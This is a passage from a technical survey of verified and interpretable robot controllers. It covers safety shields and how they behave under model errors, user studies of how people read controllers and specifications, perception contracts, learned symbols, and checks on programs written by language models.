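Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two ordinary training methods on ten simulated tasks. The methods were Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which aims for safe training. Each violated the safety property on eight of the ten tasks, and CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run on the pendulum. REVEL matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven tasks and outperformed a fixed shield on four. In a task where the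 robot had to go round an obstacle, its path bent sharply where the fixed shield took over, but was smooth with REVEL.

Proving each new shield safe took an average of 87% of the training time on eight of the ten tasks. On a road-following task, it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. Frequent interventions also slow learning, because the network's action has no effect when the shield replaces it.

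REVEL's guarantee covers a limited period and depends on a worst-case model of the dynamics, which Anderson and colleagues wrote by hand for each task. For example, they replaced sines and cosines with straight lines above and below the curve. The model stays fixed during training, which they list as a limitation.

### When the model is wrong

A shielded network can be more vulnerable to model errors than the symbolic controller alone, because the shield lets the network use up the formula's wide margin for error. Suppose the growth factor of the robot on a line is 1.3, but the shield uses 1.1. The formula alone keeps the robot safe, as it does for any factor up to 1.5. But the shielded network may propose a correction of only −0.09 at $x = 0.9$. The shield accepts it because it predicts that the robot can go no further than $0.99 - 0.09 + 0.1 = 1$. The robot can actually reach $1.17 - 0.09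 + 0.1 = 1.18$.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, measured this effect on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield required the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance,

$$\frac{m v^2}{2F_b},$$

where $m$ is the vehicle's mass, $v$ its speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ its maximum braking force. The shield assumed a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. The researchers then changed the vehicle and left the shield as it was. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. At a braking force of 0.5, for instance, the vehicle needs four times the distance to stop.

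Correcting the shield's numbers removed the collisions at every setting tested. With weak brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often, and training the network further made little difference in most settings. The correction depends on somebody knowing that the brakes have changed, because if they wear out and nobody measures them, the shield keeps using the old braking distance.

Another option is to estimate the unknown quantity while the robot runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proves that a shield is safe for any values within stated bounds, and software tightens those bounds as measurements arrive. For the robot on a line, the shield might begin with a growth factor between 1.0 and 1.4. At $x = 0.9$, it would require a correction of −0.36 or stronger. If measurements narrowed the range to 1.05–1.15, a correction of −0.135 would be enough. The proof stays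 valid as long as the true value lies within the bounds.

A shield can also learn the whole model from experience, but it gives weaker protection at first. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield estimates the probability of each transition as the agent explores. In most test environments, the agent had about as many safety violations as it did with a shield that used the true model. These violations happened during training, so the method suits simulators better than robots for which a single accident is unacceptable.

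Model errors matter less when the robot operates far from its limits. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that also decide how long to wait before their next action, with a shield that can force the shortest wait. A simulated pendulum had a safety margin of 1.9 degrees. When its mass was 30% lower than the model assumed, the shield acted on about 30% of steps, compared with 5% when the mass was 30% higher. The pendulum stayed stable in all 100 test episodes, although the controller had to act much more often. The same errors had little effect on a quadrotor with a margin of 9 degrees, and its shield acted on at most 0.2% of steps.

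A cautious shield can also take over completely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield kept the robot perfectly safe but intervened at every step, so the network never controlled the robot. The paper concludes that performance depends on how good the backup controller is and how large a set of states it can keep safe.

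In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a network estimates which Hopper states are safe enough, so the safe set is a learned approximation. The shield reduced failures at all three noise levels tested and produced 7.9% more successes at the highest level. The success rate still fell short of the intended 99%, probably because the controller visited states unlike those in the training data.

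### Shields on physical robots

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. One recent exception is *CarryOn* (2026), which adds a shield to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The robot had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When the researchers placed an obstacle in its path, it completed the task without contact in 0 of 20 attempts. With a shield that checked the geometry of the scene, it completed the task without contact in all 20.

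Twenty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In simulation, on the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, the same shield had violation rates of 6.1%, 17.2% and 26.1% with three different models. These rates were well below the 37.7%, 42.0% and 44.8% for VLSA, another safety method, but far above the zero failures that Zhu and co-workers obtained with exact state variables and known equations.

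Shields like this follow an older engineering pattern called the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a simpler, verified one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend it for robots that use large models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They warn that the monitor often needs thresholds that don't come from a formal specification, such as how uncertain a reading may be or how close the robot may come to a boundary. Engineers have to set these by testing, which doesn't provide a formal guarantee, even if the backup controller has been proved safe.

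## Whether people can understand the translated controller

Papers on trees, formulas and programs often call them interpretable, but few researchers have tested this on people.

### Three kinds of understanding

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a controller for the mountain-car task that computes three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest score:

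| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$ |
| No push | $-0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630$ |
| Push right | $-0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$ |

Anyone with a calculator can predict the next action. At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the controller pushes right.

A person could repeat this calculation many times without seeing the strategy, which takes some algebra to find. Pushing left scores higher than pushing right when $v < 0.044x + 0.013$. Near the bottom of the valley, where $x$ is about −0.5, this threshold is −0.009, close to zero. So the controller pushes roughly in the direction the car is already moving, which builds the swing. It stops pushing when the car is moving right quickly.

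Repairing a fault is even harder. If the car kept stalling just below the top, an engineer would have to decide which of the nine numbers to change. Changing any of them shifts the boundaries between actions along the whole track, so the repair could cause a new fault somewhere else. In a decision tree, the engineer could change one leaf without changing the rest.

Which of these abilities a person needs depends on their job. An operator standing next to a robot arm mainly needs to predict its next movement. An engineer who wants to use the robot in a new building needs to understand its strategy, and to find and repair faults when it fails. An accident investigator has to work out why the robot acted as it did in one recorded state. A large tree can still help the investigator, because the recorded inputs select a single path through it. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves, so if it were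 balanced, each path would have eight or nine tests.

### Node counts and other proxies

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most papers use a measure they can compute instead. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) assumes that a tree of reasonable size with labelled variables lets a person understand a controller's behaviour without watching it run. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that nobody knows how true this is of tree controllers, because the work claiming it lacks experiments with people. The objection still applies to some recent work, such as *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which counts leaves and acknowledges that only controlled user studies can confirm the benefit of pruning.

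The number of nodes is a poor measure of how hard it is to predict an action, since a person follows only one path. Depth is better, but it doesn't measure how much someone would have to read to learn the whole strategy. Kohler and co-workers therefore measure the time a computer takes to choose an action, as a proxy for how hard one decision is to follow, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for how hard the whole program is to read. They first rewrite every controller as plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. Without this step, controllers of very different sizes got almost the same score, because library code hid most of the computation.

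They applied these measures to about 40,000 controllers extracted from neural networks. Trees did better than small networks on time, but a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of controller that offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward depended on the task. It was a small network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong.

The evidence that these measures reflect human understanding is indirect. Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants and relied on the measures agreeing with earlier user studies of classifiers. Most people take longer to multiply by 30.83 than to compare a number with a threshold, whereas a computer can do both in about the same time.

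Named variables don't guarantee that a rule makes sense either. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which is to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same amounts as the expert every time. But one of its five tests subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the plant's biomass. The program is much harder to understand than the expert's rule, even though every variable has a clear name.

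### Studies of people reading controllers

Two studies test whether people can predict a controller's actions. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants received cart-pole controllers in the form of a decision tree, a list of rules and a small network, and worked out what each would do in given states. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants saw a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and inferred the tree's action. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and after four trials each participant rated their trust in the tree on a five-point scale.

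Even perfect predictions in these studies would be limited evidence that translation helps people understand controllers. The small network in the cart-pole study had no activation functions, so it just computed weighted sums and was much simpler than the networks researchers usually translate. The Ms. Pac-Man study tested a single tree without a comparison. Participants in both studies could also see the controller while making predictions, so they only had to follow written rules, which people can do without understanding the strategy.

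In a 2024 study by Kohler's group, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong controllers produced by four methods. They judged how easily they could see which inputs mattered, how the controller used each input, and whether it chose the right action for the right reason. The group's own tree programs received the highest ratings on all three. But a practitioner can find a program clear and still misread it. The researchers also call the study limited and want to include people outside machine learning.

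Verma, Marpally and Srivastava describe what an agent can do, but not the rules it follows. The user supplies a vocabulary of facts about the world, and the method tests the agent in a simulator to find its capabilities and the conditions and effects of each. For the delivery robot with two memory states, an entry might be: "Deliver a part. The robot must be holding a part. Afterwards, the part is on the bench." In their user studies, people found such descriptions easier to understand and reason with than descriptions of the agent's basic actions. The experiments used simulated games without randomness in which the full state was visible. These descriptions could help an operator decide what to ask a robot to do, but they would not help an engineer find out why the robot turned the wrong way at a junction.

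### Finding and repairing a fault

The clearest benefit of a readable controller may be the ability to edit it. Kohler's group repaired two of their tree programs for Atari games by hand. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for bringing them to the surface, so neither the network nor the program extracted from it learned to do so. The researchers added one line at the top of the program to send the submarine up once it has a diver on board. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

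The fault in Pong was less obvious. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.9%. A network can therefore learn to rely on the paddle's position instead of the ball's, and it will then play badly against an opponent that stops moving after each return. One of the six tests in the extracted program used the opponent's position. The researchers replaced it with the ball's position. The program then played as well as before against the usual opponent and no longer got worse against the one that stopped. An earlier solution was to hide the opponent and train a new network.

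In both cases, Kohler and colleagues knew the fault from earlier research before they looked at the program. Their repairs therefore show that an expert can fix a known fault in a small program, but not that an engineer would have noticed the fault by reading the program. The Seaquest program had only 32 nodes, and the same group considers large trees like those VIPER produces too deep for people to follow.

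### Checking a specification by reading it

Only people can judge whether a specification expresses what they want. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. Their 62 participants saw the starting layout of a simplified game of capture the flag, in which a robot had to pick up a flag and bring it home without being caught by stationary opponents. Participants also saw a set of constraints in signal temporal logic and had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet them.

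Participants averaged 45% correct. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were right more than half the time on valid specifications but less than half the time when the constraints allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error, because it means approving a specification that permits an accident.

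The format of the specifications had no significant effect on how well participants did. Participants saw a formula, an indented English version or a decision tree, and each could see all three over the course of the experiment. They preferred the English version but did no better with it. The length and nesting of the specifications also had no significant effect, although all of them were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. This gives little support for using formula length as a proxy for understanding.

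People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but there were only 13 of them, and they were equally confident when they were wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic, including among people with training in formal methods. Some of its participants judged whether a single run satisfied a formula, which is easier than considering every possible run. Siu and co-workers reanalysed those answers and found that these participants did better than the people in their own experiment. In one group, however, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones for runs that violated the formula.

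Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group drew runs that supported each answer, a second also received automatic feedback on whether those runs met the specification, and a control group only read. The groups scored 66%, 67% and 62% respectively. The differences were not significant, though drawing runs roughly doubled the time participants spent. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they were wrong about a third of the time, which is too often for an engineer to rely on such a check.

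One participant, whose strategy was better than most, imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the constraints would let it. This is the idea behind falsification, and software could help people apply it. Hurley and co-workers suggest using the numerical score in signal temporal logic to find runs that only just satisfy a specification. A person would then judge a few borderline examples instead of imagining every possible run.

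These experiments used an abstract game, and most participants were new to temporal logic, so professional engineers might do better on a system they know well. But there is little evidence that they would. Siu and co-workers reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

### Why readability and verifiability come apart

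A solver is good at considering every case, which people find the hardest part of this task, so it can quickly check the 769-node Pong tree, which few people could read. By contrast, the pendulum formula from the earlier symbolic search fits on one line, but its endless loops appear only when the controller applies it repeatedly. Understanding what a controller does in each state isn't enough to foresee what happens after a hundred steps.

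Verifiability and interpretability often improve together. In the 2025 experiments by Kohler's group, the verification time of ReLU networks fell steeply as the networks became simpler by the group's two measures. The group also reports that some researchers use verification time to measure interpretability. But the solver only had to determine whether a network could choose certain actions in a given region of states. Even if a solver can answer that question quickly, a person may not be able to answer it.

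### Explaining the original network instead

An engineer who wants to understand a controller could keep the network and explain it directly. This avoids any loss of performance, and the explanation describes the controller that the robot runs. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, argue that a suitable network can be interpretable cell by cell. They took the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move forwards or backwards when touched, kept its wiring and trained its parameters for control tasks. On the cart-pole, one sensory neuron responds when the pole leans one way and another when it leans the other way. After training in simulation, a circuit of this kind also parked a physical rover. But the circuit has only four sensory neurons, so it could handle just two of the cart-pole's four state variables.

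*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to other small networks. The researchers record the robot's state and each neuron's output, then fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's output from the state. Each path through the tree gives a rule for when the neuron produces a certain range of outputs. They also train a classifier to infer the path from the neuron's output, so software can report which rule applies even if the robot has only a camera and can't measure its state directly.

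A network is easier to explain if each kind of situation corresponds to one neuron. One of their measures, the mutual information gap, captures this. Leaving out a correction for overlapping paths, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};P_k)-I(z_{\text{next}};P_k)}{H(P_k)},$$

where $K$ is the number of paths, $H(P_k)$ is the uncertainty about whether the robot is on path $k$, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty a neuron's output removes. The neurons $z_{\text{best}}$ and $z_{\text{next}}$ are the two that track the path most closely. The gap is 1 if one neuron tracks each path perfectly and no other neuron tracks it at all, and 0 if two neurons track it equally well.

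Wang and co-workers compared six network designs on a pendulum, the half-cheetah and a simulated car that steers from camera images. A later relative of the worm circuit had the largest gap on all three tasks, at 0.37, 0.22 and 0.39, compared with 0.31, 0.19 and 0.20 for the next best design. When this network controlled the half-cheetah, the activity of one neuron tracked the phases of the robot's stride. Another neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forwards, so an engineer could use it as a warning signal.

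It is less certain that a larger gap makes a network easier for people to understand. Wang and colleagues did not test this with human participants. They compared the gap with the number and length of the rules and the number of new terms in them, because an earlier study by other researchers had linked these features to how quickly people respond and how satisfied they are. The correlations on the driving task were between 0.66 and 0.77, but each was based on only six networks. The rules also describe single moments and can use only state variables that a person chose in advance.

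Supporters of translation reply that an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, shows which inputs matter but not how the controller uses them. Such a map might reveal that a Pong network relies on the opponent's paddle, but an engineer would have to retrain the network to change this. In the program, replacing one variable was enough.

This reply holds only if the robot runs the program. If the network stays in control, a tree that imitates it is another approximate explanation, and it may be wrong in the state an accident investigator is asking about.

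## Camera images, symbols and large robot models

The rules in a symbolic controller refer to facts such as an angle, a distance or whether a cup is in the gripper. A robot with a camera has to work these facts out from images, usually with a neural network. If $s$ is the true state and $e$ stands for the lighting, the weather and anything else that affects the picture, then

$$I = c(s, e), \qquad \hat s = h(I), \qquad a = \pi(\hat s).$$

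The camera $c$ produces an image $I$, the estimator $h$ turns it into an estimated state $\hat s$, and the controller $\pi$ uses the estimate to choose an action $a$. A proof about a symbolic controller usually covers only the controller and the robot's dynamics, and assumes that $\hat s$ equals the true state or differs from it by a known amount. Even the Pong tree used positions that researchers had extracted for it, although its oracle took the screen image as input.

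Suppose a delivery robot has to stop if an obstacle is less than 0.5 m away, and a proof shows that a robot that obeys this rule never hits anything. Low sun shines into the camera, and the estimator outputs 0.6 m when the true distance is 0.45 m. The controller uses this estimate, so the robot drives on and hits the obstacle, even though the rule is easy to read and the proof is still valid.

### Bounding the estimator's error

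If the engineer knows that the estimator is never wrong by more than 0.15 m, they can fix this by making the robot stop whenever the estimate is below 0.65 m. Every true distance below 0.5 m then triggers a stop, but the robot may also stop when the obstacle is almost 0.8 m away, since the estimate could be 0.15 m too low. Knowing more about the error can reduce these needless stops. For example, if the estimator always reads between 0.05 and 0.15 m too far, the same threshold works, and needless stops occur only at true distances below 0.6 m.

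It is hard to prove such a bound for a neural estimator, partly because nobody can write down which images correspond to which distances. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use an intermediate specification called a perception contract. For each true state $x$, the contract $M(x)$ is a set of readings that the estimator may give. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment under consideration, the estimator's reading lies in $M(x)$.
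- **Correctness:** the closed loop meets its specification whichever readings in $M(x)$ the controller receives.

For the robot on a line with $u = -0.6x$, the contract might allow any reading within 0.6 of the true position. The next position is then at most $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.96$ from the target, so the interval from −1 to 1 is still invariant. A contract that allowed errors up to 1 would be easier for the estimator to meet, but the bound would rise to 1.2 and the proof would fail.

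The correctness condition is an ordinary verification problem. For conformance, Li and colleagues rely on data. They sample states and environments, fit the centre of $M(x)$ by regression, and choose a radius large enough to include the required share of readings. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ sampled readings conforms, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true share $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

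Reducing the gap to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples. Even if all of them conform to the contract, up to 1% of readings may not, which at ten images a second means an average of up to one nonconforming reading every ten seconds. Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million samples. The formula also assumes that the engineer fixed the contract before drawing the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so a careful engineer would check it again on new ones.

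The proof requires every reading to conform, but sampling can show only that most do under the mix of conditions sampled. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says researchers still check conformance empirically because the perception software and its dependence on the environment are so complex.

Perception contracts are still useful for finding out when a robot should not operate. Li and colleagues studied an automatic landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres away, and a drone that flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. The two systems have six and twelve state variables respectively, and their perception software is far beyond what network verifiers can handle. Their algorithm narrows the range of environments until it either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample. For both systems, it found conditions under which the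 proof succeeds, given the contract. It also found conditions that could make a landing unsafe, such as a low sun, so an operator could forbid automatic landings at those times.

Another way to bound the error is to take its largest value in the training data and add a margin for the states in between. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) does this with a Lipschitz constant, as engineers do when they bound the difference between two controllers. But with camera images the error can change abruptly, for example when the robot moves out of a shadow, and then no small Lipschitz constant is valid.

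An engineer can also model the camera's geometry mathematically and analyse that model together with the controller. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this for aircraft landing. The analysis gave strong guarantees, but the model took expertise to build and suited only that application.

### Symbols that a robot learns by acting

A distance estimate has an error that someone can at least measure in metres. For a symbol such as "this object can go inside that one", somebody first has to decide which images make it true. Engineers can choose the symbols themselves and train a network to recognise each one, but then the robot can reason only about distinctions that they foresaw. Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSym*, let the distinctions come from the robot's own actions:

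1. A simulated robot arm pokes spheres, cubes, cylinders and cups from the front, side and top. It records a depth image of each object beforehand, and afterwards records how far the object moved and how the force on its wrist changed.
2. An encoder network $f$ compresses the image $o$ into a few binary digits. A decoder $g$ has to predict the effect $y$ from those digits and the action $a$ alone. Training minimises $\tfrac12\sum_i \|g(f(o_i), a_i) - y_i\|^2$, so the digits must capture whatever matters for the effect.
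3. The robot then stacks objects on one another, and a second network learns further digits that describe pairs of objects.
4. A decision tree learns to predict the effect of stacking from all these digits.
5. Each path through the tree becomes a planning operator. The tests along the path are its preconditions, and the leaf gives the probability of each effect.

The researchers added digits until the predictions stopped improving, at two digits for single objects and one for pairs. Two digits give four categories. The encoder placed 99.9% of spheres in one, every cup in another and 93.0% of horizontal cylinders in a third. Cubes and upright cylinders shared the fourth, because poking them has the same effects. The digit for pairs roughly indicates whether a cup is larger than the object above it. The digits have no names, so the researchers had to look at the results and supply words such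 as "rollable" and "insertable".

A similar network trained to reproduce the images instead of predicting effects gave almost useless categories. The same category was the most common for all five types of object.

The tree had 24 leaves and predicted the right effect 94.8% of the time. One of its rules predicts a certain stacking effect with probability 0.959 when an object that rolls in all directions is placed on an insertable object that is no larger. A standard planner used such rules to build towers from 20 random arrangements of objects. Planning succeeded in 95% of them and execution in 70%. The researchers had to add some predicates and actions by hand so that the planner could count objects and track the tower's height.

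The method judges its symbols only by how well they help predict the effects the robot records. Until the robot began stacking, its symbols didn't distinguish large cups from small ones, because nothing in its experience did. The encoder takes only depth data as input, so a glass cube and a wooden cube of the same size would get the same symbol, and a plan that is safe for wood could break the glass. Ugur and colleagues add that symbols that predict one action well aren't necessarily the best for planning several, and newer methods therefore choose symbols by how well the resulting plans work. These methods can make the symbols more useful, but a proof about a plan would still have to assume that the encoder assigned the right symbol to each object.

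### Models that go straight from images to actions

A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction to movements without a separate estimator or list of symbols. VLA-Adapter, a small model of this kind, includes a language model with about half a billion parameters, over a million times as many as the 450 in the 64-unit cart-pole network.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such models the main route towards robots that can follow free-form instructions in *NS-VLA*. Their results also show how much performance depends on what the camera sees. They trained VLA-Adapter on five demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 71.2% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but in 45.4% on a version that varies the camera angle, lighting, background, wording and other conditions.

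The number of parameters doesn't in itself prevent translating a whole model, because an algorithm like VIPER needs only the network's outputs. The inputs are a bigger obstacle. A test on the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a reader, and a decision tree made of such tests would probably be enormous. To use meaningful inputs, an engineer would have to list every object and relation that an instruction might mention and build an estimator for each. The resulting translation would cover the model's decisions but depend on a new perception system whose errors nobody has bounded.

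NS-VLA keeps the neural model and adds explicit rules about the stages of a task. Before the robot moves, a grammar with no learned parameters divides the instruction into steps, using seven verbs, including "pick", "place" and "close". For "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it", the steps are to pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. The neural model receives the original instruction and the current step, and produces the movements.

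A pointer tracks the current step. It can advance only one step at a time, and only if a neural classifier classifies the step as complete and a symbolic rule is also satisfied. For "pick", the rule requires that the last gripper command was "close" and that the fingers are still some distance apart, which suggests something is between them. For steps that end with a release, the robot must have held something during the step and then opened the gripper.

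The rule uses the gripper's own measurements, so bad lighting can't affect it. But finger distance doesn't show which object the robot is holding, so the rule would still pass if the robot picked up the wrong bowl. For steps that don't depend on gripping, the rule always passes, and the result depends only on the classifier. Zhu, Wu and colleagues prove that the robot leaves each step except the last only after the rule "certifies" it, but this certification checks nothing in steps where the rule always passes.

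With the rule, 68.2% of the pointer's moves matched an actual milestone in the simulator within a short time, compared with 23.2% without it. The classifier relies partly on the model's internal features, so these results are also a reason for caution about judging a task's progress from such features without an independent measurement.

Removing the symbolic rule from the full system slightly lowered its success rate on tasks with several steps, from 40.6% of 500 trials to 39.0%. Further training of the neural model on its own successful attempts added 12.4 percentage points. On a physical arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40, but this comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

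The written plan is also an imperfect guide to what the robot will do. When the researchers reworded the drawer instruction as a polite request ending in "make sure its closed", the grammar produced only a "pick" step and a "place" step, with no separate step for closing the drawer. The robot completed the task anyway, presumably because the neural model still had the full instruction.

### Checking robot programs before they run

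A language model can also write a program that calls ready-made skills, such as opening a drawer or grasping an object. A solver can examine this program before the robot moves, which it can't do with a stream of movements from a vision-language-action model.

NESYRO, which Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, uses two symbolic tools. A language model writes a task specification and a Python program, and the Z3 solver checks the program against the specification. If the check fails, the language model revises the program. A planner then goes through the skills in order and scores each one 1 if the known facts meet its preconditions and 0 if they don't. NESYRO multiplies this score by a second language model's estimate of how plausible the skill is in the current situation. If the product is too low, the robot first looks for the missing information,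 for instance by testing whether a drawer is locked.

Ahn and colleagues tested NESYRO on a physical Franka arm that lacked some of the facts it needed. They compared it with Code as Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes the program without these checks:

| Task | Code as Policies | NESYRO | NESYRO with all facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 7.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
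| Interacting with objects, such as opening a drawer | 30.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Preparatory actions, such as turning on a light | 0.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Longer tasks | 5.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| All tasks | 10.6% | 57.5% | 68.8% |

The number of irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. The score for preparatory actions was low mainly because the arm often failed to press the light switch accurately, not because of the programs. NESYRO checks the order and preconditions of the skills, but not the movements inside them.

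The neural score also contributed to the improvement. In simulation, success fell from 61.9% to 44.3% without the planner's check, and to 37.1% without the language model's estimate. A stronger language model could also make up for missing checks. On longer simulated tasks, OpenAI's o3 with Code as Policies succeeded in 45.0% of trials, the same as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini with NESYRO. With NESYRO, o3 reached 75.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the benefit may be different for current ones.

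NESYRO receives its observations as finished statements such as "the drawer is locked", so it does not address perception. If a camera system produced a false statement, both tools would accept it. The specification can also be wrong, since the same language model writes it and the program. If the model takes "the cup by the sink" to mean the wrong cup, the specification and the program can contain the same mistake, and Z3 will find that they agree.

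*An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes NRTrans, a system with a much narrower check. A language model translates an instruction into a small programming language with commands such as `forward`, `approach` and `grasp`. A compiler then checks each command's spelling, the number and type of its parameters, and the punctuation. It returns any errors in plain words so that the model can fix them.

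These checks helped GPT-4o write programs that compile. When it received no example programs, 12 of its 25 programs compiled at the first attempt, and 23 did after corrections. But the "correctness guarantees" in the title concern syntax. With examples, GPT-4o produced 24 programs that compiled, and the researchers judged that 21 would do the task, without considering the robot's location and pose. The program `forward 5;` compiles even if there is a wall two metres ahead, and the language has no conditions or loops that would let a program react to the wall.

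### Letting models propose and solvers check

Zheng and colleagues generalise this division of labour in their October 2026 agenda. They argue that large models should propose programs, specifications, proofs and translations, and that independent tools should check them. When a check fails, the model receives the counterexample or error message and tries again. An engineer then has to trust only the specification and the checker, even if the model is unreliable. They compare this with a technique for ordinary compilers, in which software checks each translated program against its source because proving the whole compiler correct is too difficult.

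Much of the work on translated controllers already follows this pattern. A neural network or language model supplies the controller, and a solver checks it. The steel-rolling experiment showed that such checks can be quick, so the agenda's proposal is practical for programs with clear requirements.

But that experiment also showed that the checking software can be faulty and the specification incomplete. If a language model also writes the specification, a person still has to judge whether it expresses what they want, and the user studies of temporal logic suggest that people often misjudge this.

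Perception is harder to verify in this way. A solver can check a program against a specification, but it can't check a claim that the gripper is holding a cup, because it has no independent definition of a cup. Zheng and colleagues warn that an error in turning images into symbols can produce correctly formatted output and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. For example, a drone that labels a pond as flat ground could produce a logically valid proof that it is safe to land there.

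They propose attaching a contract to the perception system that states when its output is reliable and how uncertain it is. When those conditions fail or the uncertainty is too high, the system should report "unknown" instead of a guess. The delivery robot could then treat "unknown" as an obstacle and stop. This would work if the robot could detect that the sun was shining into its camera. If the estimator reported 0.6 m with high confidence, the robot would still drive.
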